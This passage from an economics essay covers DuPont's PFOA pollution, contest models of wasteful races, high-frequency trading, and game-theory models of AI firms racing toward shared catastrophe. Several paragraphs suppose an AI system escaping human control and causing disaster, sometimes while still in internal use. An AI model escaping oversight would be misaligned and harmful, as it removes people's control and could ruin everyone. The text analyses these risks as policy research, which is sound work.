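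The weakest part of Shapira and Zingales's argument is the probability that DuPont would have to pay. They list four unlikely events that led to the payments. A corporate defence lawyer took the first case because of a family connection, DuPont's lawyers wrote careless emails, West Virginia's courts had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring, and the winning lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study. If these events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time. But DuPont could have been caught in other ways. With ten independent routes to a large payment, each with a 6 percent chance, at least one would succeed nearly half the time.

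3M's history shows at least one more route. An earlier version of the paper, Shapira and Zingales (2017), contrasted DuPont with 3M, which had not had to pay damages in court. The next year, 3M settled with the state of Minnesota for $850 million, according to the congressional hearing *The Devil They Knew* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Shapira and Zingales reply that the Minnesota case progressed largely because of evidence from the DuPont lawsuits, so the two routes were not independent. Even so, a company that pollutes for decades is at risk if anyone, anywhere, finds the first piece of evidence.

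The documents do not show managers making this calculation either. Schmid recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate the emissions in a way that did not penalise the business. The scanned summary gives no probability of being caught, and it does not appear to contain the profit estimate that Shapira and Zingales attribute to it. The 19 percent threshold does not depend on that estimate. Shapira and Zingales also cite a description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue", but elsewhere in their article they date that realisation to the early 1990s. DuPont's June 1984 charts, *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems*, listed lawsuits and bad press as risks without estimating their size.

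Shapira and Zingales show that a manager who foresaw the later bills could still have found it profitable to pollute. They accept that the documents do not prove a conscious decision to harm anyone. At the last trial before the 2017 settlement, DuPont argued that it had rejected incineration because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. The argument failed, partly because company records listed cost as a reason.

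Payments since 2017 hardly change the result. Daly (2026), in *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'*, reports a federal settlement with Chemours, the company to which DuPont transferred its Teflon business. *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a second settlement, which Law360 values at $590 million. Discounted to 1984, they are together worth at most about $20 million, and they partly concern other chemicals and plants. Counting them in full would lower the threshold only to 16 percent.

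### Why courts, regulators and reputation acted so late

The lawsuits began after Wilbur Tennant's cattle sickened and died beside a landfill where DuPont had dumped 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, according to Rich (2016), a magazine account of the case. DuPont had tested the creek there and knew it was contaminated, but a report by vets whom DuPont and the EPA had chosen blamed the family for caring for the animals poorly. The Tennants' lawyer, Robert Bilott, got a court order for the company's files in 2000 and read more than 110,000 pages. When he prepared to take his findings to the EPA, DuPont asked a court to silence him and failed (Type Investigations, 2015).

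DuPont had tried to limit such evidence. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down, and in 1991, when scientists asked for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Most plaintiffs would also have accepted a confidential settlement, because a company will pay extra for silence and the plaintiffs gain nothing from warning strangers. The threat of liability thus gave DuPont reason both to reduce the harm and to hide it, and hiding it cost less than reducing it.

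Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA could demand tests only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, which companies were supposed to supply. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports and received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, and when it found more than its own limit of 1 part per billion in local water, it replaced that limit with 150 parts per billion. It also hired former officials to deal with their old agencies. *Public Meeting Regarding C8* (West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection, 2002) gives the EPA's interim limit in 2002 as 14 parts per billion, which is 3,500 times the 4 parts per trillion that the agency has since adopted.

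The damage to DuPont's reputation came too late to worry the people responsible. Serious press coverage began in 2003, by which time 19 of the company's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no articles linking the other ten to the pollution. Local newspapers relied on DuPont's advertising, and neighbours shunned the Tennants for threatening the town's main employer. Meanwhile, DuPont promoted itself as environmentally friendly, with a television advertisement in which sea lions appear to applaud the company (The Pop History Dig). This is consistent with the share-price studies, which found that firms' reputations suffered little when they harmed outsiders.

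In 2015 DuPont spun off its Teflon business as Chemours, which took on much of the PFOA liability. Chemours later sued, alleging that DuPont had massively understated what that liability would cost. The courts dismissed the suit, and the companies then agreed to resolve their disputes (Claims Journal 2021). The spin-off let DuPont refer journalists' questions to another company, though Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the PFOA lawsuits were the main reason for it.

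The use of PFOA ended in stages. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical, after one of its employees had taken concerns to the regulator, and DuPont responded by making its own. The EPA then asked eight companies to join a voluntary programme to cut emissions by 95 percent by 2010 and work towards eliminating them by 2015 (*2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program*). The companies joined in 2006, just after DuPont's class-action and EPA settlements. DuPont met the first target and stopped using PFOA by 2013. Twenty years earlier, a 1993 memo quoted in Rich's article, *The lawyer who became DuPont's worst nightmare*, had announced a "viable candidate" for a substitute that seemed less toxic. DuPont eventually adopted GenX, which belongs to the same chemical family as PFOA, and scientists have not settled how safe it is.

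### Comparing the three

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | PFOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm | Workers, then everyone who breathed exhaust | Everyone, through ultraviolet light | Workers and people who drank the water |
| Early warning to makers | Workers' deaths, 1924 | Published research, 1974 | Own animal studies, 1960s; tap water, 1984 |
| Money at stake | Ethyl sold for $200 million in 1962 | DuPont sales of $600 million a year | DuPont profit of $100–200 million a year |
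| Substitute | Ethanol, known in the 1920s | Cheap for spray cans, expensive for refrigerators | A candidate by 1993 |
| End of main use in the US | 1996 | 1996 | 2013 to 2015 |
| Main cause of the end | Rules on exhaust and lead | A treaty, after new science | Lawsuits, then EPA pressure |

None of the three businesses ended because it was losing money under its original rules. Profit and loss mattered more once the rules changed, because competing firms then had a reason to look for substitutes and were good at finding them. Refiners learned to make good petrol without lead, refrigerator makers redesigned their machines, and by about 2010 the chemical industry had developed more than 150 replacements for PFOA and related chemicals, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Firms that had said for years that changing would ruin them made the change within about a decade.

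Spray cans are the exception, because buyers and sellers began switching away from CFCs before the ban. The harm was public knowledge, the alternative was cheap, and shoppers could tell the two products apart. Buyers of Teflon pans knew nothing about PFOA, and drivers who chose leaded petrol saved money on every tank.

These examples cannot show how often markets fail to stop harmful work. They are famous because the harm was large and lasted for decades. One company was involved in all three, and one inventor in two. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont deliberately, as a respected company that theory would expect to behave well. The case can refute the claim that reputation and the prospect of lawsuits are always enough to prevent harm, but it cannot show how many similar companies did install an incinerator.

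Suppose that firms start 1,000 harmful lines of work in a century. Of these, 900 lose money and close within two years, customers or insurers end another 90, and ten last for decades. The 900 leave little behind except some bankruptcy files, so a historian working from court records and newspapers would find the ten and might conclude that markets restrain nothing.

The missing cases can also make the market look better at restraining harm than it is. Shapira and Zingales think the public might still not know about PFOA if DuPont had dumped less of it beside the Tennants' farm, and nobody can count the harms that remain hidden. A fairer test would begin with a list of products drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them. A researcher might start with the 11,000 reports that companies sent to the EPA in 1991 and check which of the chemicals in them the makers dropped, how soon, and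 whether a loss, a lawsuit or a rule came first.

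## Races in which everyone spends and society loses

DuPont's pollution destroyed value by making people ill. A negative-sum race can destroy value without harming anyone's health, as when two firms advertise to take each other's customers. Economists have a standard model of how much the rivals in such a contest will spend.

### The contest

Suppose several firms compete for a prize, such as a patent or control of a market, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A firm that spends $3 million while the others spend a combined $7 million has a 30 percent chance. The losers get nothing back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying for government favours.

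Let *V* be the prize, *x* what one firm spends and *X* what its rivals spend in total. The firm's expected profit is

*Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

Another dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by *VX*/(*x* + *X*)², and the firm keeps spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar. With *n* equal firms, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each firm spends

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and each expects a profit of *V*/*n*². The table applies these formulas to a prize of 100, of which 20 is new value. The other 80 comes from people who would have kept it without the race.

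| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to earn | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | −30 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | −60 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | −70 |

Every firm in the table expects a profit, so the race passes the profit-and-loss test. In the equation *S* = *P* + *B* − *H*, the two-firm race has a combined profit of 50, no external benefit and an external harm of 80, so *S* is −30. Extra competitors make society's loss larger here, although they usually help society by lowering prices.

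Most of the firms lose money. In the five-firm race, the winner gains 84 and the other four lose 16 each. Some may go bankrupt, but by then they have spent the money. The next prize will still attract new firms, because the average competitor makes a profit. If setting up a laboratory to enter the race costs 4, firms will keep joining until there are five, and their entry costs and spending will together use up the whole prize of 100.

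The waste is smaller when luck plays a larger part. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a more general formula, in which a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power, and a lower power leaves more to luck. If the power is one half, two firms together spend 25 percent of the prize. If it is two, they spend all of it and expect to earn nothing. The waste is larger when firms can see what their rivals have already spent. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three firms that choose their budgets one after another spend about 79 percent of the prize, compared with 67 percent if they all choose at once.

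### Why firms stay when they expect to lose

The maker of an unprofitable leaf blower can end its losses by dropping the product. But quitting a race may not end a firm's losses, because its rivals can go on to win and take its existing business.

Each firm's stake in the race is therefore the gap between winning and losing, which is how *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) defines a player's stake in a battle. Suppose two firms each have a business worth 60. A new product would let the winner take over the loser's business and create another 40 of value, so the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 60. The gap is 160, and by the contest formula each firm spends a quarter of that, or 40. Each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, which is worth 20 on average, so after spending 40 it expects to be 20 worse off than before the race.

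Both firms race anyway, because a firm that quits saves its 40 but loses its business for certain, which leaves it 60 worse off. They would both do better if neither raced, but neither can make that happen alone. One could buy the other, which would end the race but create a monopoly.

This argument explains the behaviour of established firms better than that of start-ups. A newcomer has no business to lose, so it can stay out if it expects a loss. Shareholders in an established firm can sell, but only at a price that already reflects the danger. The argument is also easy to abuse, because a manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate the damage a rival's victory would do. For example, a drug company that loses the race to one new medicine usually still has its other medicines.

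Firms spend less on a research race when the loser can also earn something. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) notes that patents protect inventions imperfectly in practice, so the loser can often profit by imitating the winner. If the winner gets 100 and the loser can make 40 by copying, winning is worth only 60 more than losing, and two firms spend 15 each instead of the 25 each they would spend if the loser got nothing.

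### Where the theory came from

Economists had long argued that firms do too little research because some of its benefits go to others. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described a force that pushes toward too much research. In the paper's example, people trade claims on next year's corn, some of which pay out only after a good harvest and some only after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell the bad-harvest claims, which are about to become worthless, and buy more of the others. Learning this first makes the trader richer, but only at the expense of the people on the other side of the trades, because there is no more corn than before.

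Disagreement makes the problem worse. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone. But two owners who each expect to win $90 will split the cost at $50 each, although at least one of them must be wrong.

In Hirshleifer's analysis, public news about the harvest is useful to everyone if farmers can still change what they plant, so he did not conclude that research is generally wasteful. Whether inventors earn too much or too little overall depends on how much they can make by trading on their early knowledge, and he found no general answer.

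Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race for a patent. Each firm makes one investment at the start, a larger investment makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of the combined research effort, much as in the Tullock contest. Adding firms brings the discovery forward. But each firm spends more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter, because firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit. Both problems arise even if the prize equals the invention's full value to society.

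Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level. Firms may work too fast and choose projects that are too cautious, and a monopolist may do research early just to keep rivals out. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, later used different assumptions and found that the market does less research than is socially best, however many firms there are. Because the result depends on the assumptions, theory alone cannot show that a particular race is wasteful.

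### A race for microseconds

Economists have measured in detail one such race, to trade shares a few millionths of a second before anyone else. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the rules of stock exchanges, which process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when public news raises its value to £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel the offer, while other fast traders send orders to buy at the old price. Whoever's message arrives first gets the penny. They all saw the same news, and the price would have adjusted a moment later anyway.

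Firms spend large sums to win these pennies. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015) mentions a privately built cable that cost $300 million in 2010. Other firms have built microwave links, because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre. Firms have also fought over land beside one exchange's data centre and over access to the roof of another's.

For years nobody knew how much was at stake in these races, because ordinary market records leave out messages that arrive too late and so show only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. The records covered the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015.

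Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82 percent of all races, which made up about 22 percent of trading in these shares.

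The average race was worth only about £2. The winnings came to roughly 0.005 percent of the value of all other trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. But investors lose very little on each trade to begin with, so ending the races would cut their cost of trading by an estimated 17 percent. The winnings were about £60 million a year in Britain, and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide if other exchanges resemble London's.

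Much of that $5 billion prize is a transfer from investors to trading firms. The waste is what the firms spend to win the prize, plus the worthwhile trades that investors skip because trading costs more. The study measures neither. Six equal firms in the simple contest would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion a year. This estimate is rough because the real firms are unequal and also use their equipment for useful work.

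Romero reports that defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and shares easier to buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues agree that fast firms are useful when they offer prices at which others can trade. They object only to the race to trade at outdated prices, and they say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about its cost.

Budish and colleagues propose letting orders accumulate for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. A lead of a few microseconds would then rarely matter. If several traders tried to buy the £10.00 share within the same tenth of a second, they would have to outbid one another, raising the price to £10.01. Firms could still use fast computers to offer prices, but they would have little reason to build another cable. Aquilina and colleagues point out that trading firms profiting from the present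 rules have a strong incentive to keep them.

### When a race is worth its cost

Trading is an extreme case because the winner produces almost nothing new, while many other races produce useful knowledge. If the five firms in the earlier example spend 80 in total and create 200 of new value, society gains 120. William Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. The prize is then a tiny part of what society gets, which suggests that such net gains are common. Losing firms can also discover things that others later use.

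The reply is strong when the discovery would not have happened without the race. If it would have happened anyway, the race's only benefit is that the discovery comes sooner or works better. Suppose a new drug is worth 60 a year to society, and one firm working alone would spend 10 to develop it. Five racing firms spend 80. If they deliver the drug two years earlier, the race adds 120 of value for an extra 70 of spending, a net gain of 50. If they deliver it only six months earlier, the race adds 30 of value and society loses 40.

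Nobody can observe how much later most technologies would have arrived without the race. A race that saves microseconds is easier to judge than one that might save several years. The calculation also leaves out external harm, which can grow if firms save time by skipping safety tests.

### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people trade speed against safety when they have a rival. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

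In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Both players also earned a few points each round, and more for unsafe choices. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

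At the two higher risks, both players could lose by racing too hard. The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both played the same way throughout, and what participants chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points if both always choose safe | Points if both always choose unsafe | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
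| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Players had a strong incentive to abandon safe play. In a nine-round game against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. Results from a separate gambling task also did not predict who would make unsafe choices in the race. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, made somewhat more unsafe choices than the other two.

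The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so, with the odds more than doubling in one analysis. The type of analysis originally planned allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With that type, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences in recklessness between pairs.

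The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices mainly when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. But among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in the lead were more likely to choose it again than those behind. The rules also gave players who were behind little reason for caution, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback.

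These results are hard to apply directly to companies. Participants played for a couple of pounds over about nine rounds, while a company's managers may spend years on a decision and answer to a board, lenders and courts. Real races usually have more than two competitors. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition added to the risk-taking. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger strangers.

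Still, the 60 and 90 percent groups did not differ, which suggests that heavier damages may not slow a race. A firm that could lose its business to a rival next year may care little whether a later accident would cost it most of its assets or nearly all of them. But participants could not leave the race and keep their earnings, as a company might by selling its business or moving to another market, so the experiment did not test whether a larger penalty would persuade anyone to quit.

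## Whether firms stop when a disaster would ruin them too

In the laboratory race, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Some technologies could instead ruin every firm in an industry, including the careful ones. If one company's AI system escaped human control and did enough damage, its rivals would lose their businesses too. This is a shared disaster risk, a danger that any one developer can create and that would ruin all of them. The market's defenders can reply to the argument about external harm that no firm profits from its own destruction, so firms that care only about money should stop before causing such a disaster.

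A firm that expects large future profits has a reason to protect them, but it may also accept a lot of risk to increase them.

### When a firm would stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop the same dangerous technology. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, which could trigger the disaster at some unknown point, so it ends once both firms stop. They can then keep earning money from what they have already built.

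If a firm carries on for another month after its rival has stopped, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It therefore carries on as long as the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate, the yearly chance of disaster. The firm's patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

Say that development raises a firm's profits by *α* = 20 percent a year, and that the hazard rate starts at *h* = 1 percent a year and grows by *κ* = 30 percent a year. The firm stops when the hazard rate reaches 20 percent, which happens after

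(1/*κ*) ln(*α*/*h*) = (1/0.3) ln(20) ≈ 10 years.

The firm eventually stops, as the market's defenders claim. But the hazard over the ten years before it stops adds up to 0.63, which means a 47 percent chance that the disaster happens first. The table compares this with what the firm would do if it counted more than its own profits.

| What the firm counts | Stops after | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
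|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profits | 10 years | 20% a year | 47% |
| Both firms' profits, under a binding contract | 7.7 years | 10% a year | 26% |
| Its own profits, plus harm to others worth ten times as much | 2 years | 1.8% a year | 3% |

The second row assumes that each firm's progress lowers the other's profits by 10 percent a year. A firm acting alone ignores its rival's loss, so it continues for longer than the two would if they decided together. The change in the third row has a much larger effect. These firms take large risks mainly because they would lose only their profits in a disaster and do not count other people's lives. In this example, a firm with no rival would take the same 47 percent risk.

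Competition matters more in other versions of the model. If firms compete for market share, they may develop the technology further than a monopolist would, and the upper limit on how far they go rises as competition intensifies. A large market with comfortable profit margins has the opposite effect, because firms have more to lose and further progress adds proportionally less.

The stopping rule changes if the danger stays after development ends, as it might with an AI system that remains in use. Stopping then prevents only the danger that further development would add. A firm that already expects ruin has little left to lose, so it will add to the danger for a smaller gain. Suppose investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year and another year of development would raise the hazard rate by one percentage point. If the hazard rate is already 10 percent, the firm continues only if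 its profits would grow by more than 5 percent. That threshold falls to 2 percent if the hazard rate is already 40 percent.

### Seeing a rival stop

After the ten-year point in the main example, each firm wants to stop if the other will stop too. If the other carries on, a firm that stops falls behind and remains in danger.

Firms avoid this problem when they can see each other stop. If one firm stops at the ten-year point and its rival sees it immediately, the rival no longer has anyone to keep up with. The hazard rate exceeds the growth of the rival's profits, so it stops too. The first firm can predict this, so it can safely stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go past this point in equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own plan. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, since the last one still running has no reason to continue. The argument requires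 stopping to be permanent. If firms could restart, the threat of a restart might keep a race going or persuade firms to stop earlier.

The firms also need to notice the stop fairly quickly and to trust each other to respond. Suppose each firm now earns $1 billion a year, and the hazard rate is a constant 25 percent a year while either firm is developing. Its own development raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's lowers them by 15 percent, and investors discount by 10 percent. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* then give these values for a firm's expected future profits:

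| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | $10 billion |
| Both race until the disaster | $3.3 billion |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | $2 billion |

If the rival takes a year on average to notice, stopping first is worth $7.3 billion, which is much better than racing. Either firm could gain by stopping first unless the average delay exceeded ten years. In the paper's own numerical example the threshold is fifteen years, if its discount rate of 0.1 is annual. Slow detection alone therefore looks like a fairly weak reason for firms to race to ruin. With shorter delays the firms stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat too far. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

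Distrust is more dangerous. Suppose the rival may be a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a sane firm that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. If the rival notices immediately and has a chance *p* of stopping in response, then stopping first is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) billion dollars. That beats the $3.3 billion from racing only if *p* is above one sixth. If both firms put the chance lower than that, they race until the disaster happens, even if each would have stopped had the other stopped first. Delay raises the threshold to 25 percent if news takes a year on average to arrive, and to 58 percent if it takes five.

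Quicker news of whether a rival has stopped does not always help. If two firms agree to stop on the same day, each can cheat by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped, and it loses less by cheating when confirmation comes quickly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate is so high that a race would probably end in disaster within about a year. If each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the agreement can hold when news takes two and a half years but fails when news takes one year. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months.

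### Keeping pace with safety research

Few companies would agree to stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms will choose pacing without a government to make them. Pacing means developing more slowly than they could so that safety research can keep up. In the paper's model, firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances steadily at less than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes beyond that, a disaster becomes possible and stays possible, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

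In a simple version, any lead over safety research brings the same hazard rate. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm developing at top speed raises its own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Profits then grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race at top speed and by 10 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer it if the hazard rate is below 10 percent a year.

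A firm may be ahead of a rival that will always race. Only the leader's position creates danger, so the leader can remove the danger by slowing to the speed of safety research, at least until the rival catches up. Slowing down cuts the leader's growth from 40 percent to 20 percent. If the hazard rate is above 20 percent, the leader is still better off slowing down, even though the rival will never cooperate.

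| Hazard rate while racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Race |
| 10% to 20% a year | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Pace, because constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the fraction of top speed at which safety research moves, *α* is the growth from a firm's own development and *β* is the loss from its rival's. When the hazard rate rises with the lead over safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace the rising rate with the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

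In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, so each could agree to pace for as long as the other does and to race forever if the other breaks the deal. At hazard rates below 10 percent a year, neither firm wants such an agreement. At 8 percent, racing gives a 55 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and both firms still expect to earn more by racing. The firms in this model again lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the losses to society. If they don't, only someone outside the industry has a reason to slow them down.

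Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms gain less by outrunning it. If safety research moved at three quarters of top speed, the boundaries in the example would fall to 5 and 10 percent. Greater danger also favours pacing. So does patience when the hazard rises with the lead, because patient investors care more about the later, more dangerous years of a race. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development, if the hazard rises in proportion to the lead. The leader may also race on if safety research is already far behind, because waiting for it would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

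Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system stays secret for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks the deal can then race unseen and keep its lead, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. In the example, with investors who discount by 25 percent a year, pacing works with a delay of up to about four years if the hazard rate is 15 percent, but only about eight months if it is 11 percent. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard rate is below 10 percent, and works with any delay if it is above 20 percent.

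Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could help firms pace their development by making internal progress visible. The version of their model with secrecy assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until release. That is doubtful for AI, because a system could cause a disaster while its developer was still using it internally. If so, the case for outside inspection is stronger than the model implies.

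### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi and colleagues, whose one-firm model gave a benchmark for liability, also study two firms deciding when to release a product that may be unsafe. Each can again release immediately or test first. A firm whose product causes a disaster pays some of the damage and withdraws the product, but survives. If only one firm releases immediately and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

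Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million a period if the products are safe, and the firms must pay a total of $300 million if they are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 30 percent. The two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and a test always gives the right answer. The table shows a firm's expected profit over two periods.

| The firm | Its rival | Profit if the first mover keeps 80% of the market | Profit if it keeps 70% |
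|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | $35 million | $35 million |
| Releases | Tests | $36 million | $29 million |
| Releases | Releases | $25 million | $25 million |
| Tests | Releases | $14 million | $21 million |

If the first mover keeps 80 percent, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both release early, and each earns $10 million less than if both had tested. If the first mover keeps only 70 percent, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. At 60 percent, both firms test. This first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share from being first, can come from data that early users supply or from the trouble of switching to another product.

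The two firms are less likely to race if their products have unrelated flaws, because one product may fail and leave the other without a competitor. Releasing early benefits a firm most when it expects to face a rival with a safe product. Choi and colleagues therefore worry about AI companies that all build on similar methods, because similarity makes early release more tempting and the products more likely to fail together.

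Firms can also wait too long. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 35 percent, the test catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release immediately, each expects to earn $12.5 million, and if both test, each expects $9.5 million. But a firm that releases alone expects to lose $1 million, while its rival watches what happens and expects to earn $26 million. Each firm would rather let the other find out whether the product is safe, so neither releases immediately.

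This delay is "too long" only when judged by the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe product would do far more damage than the firms would have to pay for, the delay may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms tend to release too early when the risk is low. They wait too long when it is higher, and both rightly hold back when it is very high. But a firm can learn from a rival's disaster only if it survives that disaster itself.

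### More firms in the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early model of this kind. It examines how much safety teams choose to give up for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI, and how that choice depends on what they know about their own and their rivals' progress.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that its AGI destroys everything. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and the risk rises.

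Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each one races to achieve AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A firm can have reason to join a race even when a catastrophe would ruin it. Suppose winning is worth 20 to the firm and a catastrophe would cost it 100. If it stays out, its rival brings a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so the firm expects to lose 30. If it joins, the added haste raises the chance to 35 percent, but the firm has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It then expects to gain 6.5 and lose 35, a total of −28.5. That is slightly better than staying out, so the firm joins, even though neither firm would lose anything if neither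 raced. The firm would not profit from its own destruction, but it joins because staying out would still leave it exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, but the effect reverses above the critical number of firms. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. According to the UChicago Harris article, a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower itself, and a company spending billions on the race might support regulation because rules that bind every firm ease the pressure to give up safety to keep up.

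A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize, but the risk of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A single developer would be fairly careful. Two rivals are the worst case, and each further rival makes the players somewhat safer, provided that winning is worth no more to them than avoiding the catastrophe.

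In Polborn's model, more rivals lower the risk of catastrophe because ruin is equally bad for a firm however many others it takes down, while a small advantage is less likely to win the prize in a crowded field. Suppose a firm would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and a firm whose technology is 1 percent stronger has about 35 percent better odds against each rival. The risk is then about 42 percent with two firms, 38 percent with five and 34 percent with ten. Polborn's formula gives 21 percent for ten firms, but it checks only that no firm would gain from a small change of plan. At that level of risk, a firm could gain by making its technology 10 percent stronger in one jump. Extra rivals therefore still reduce the risk in this example, but only a little.

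### An estimate for AI

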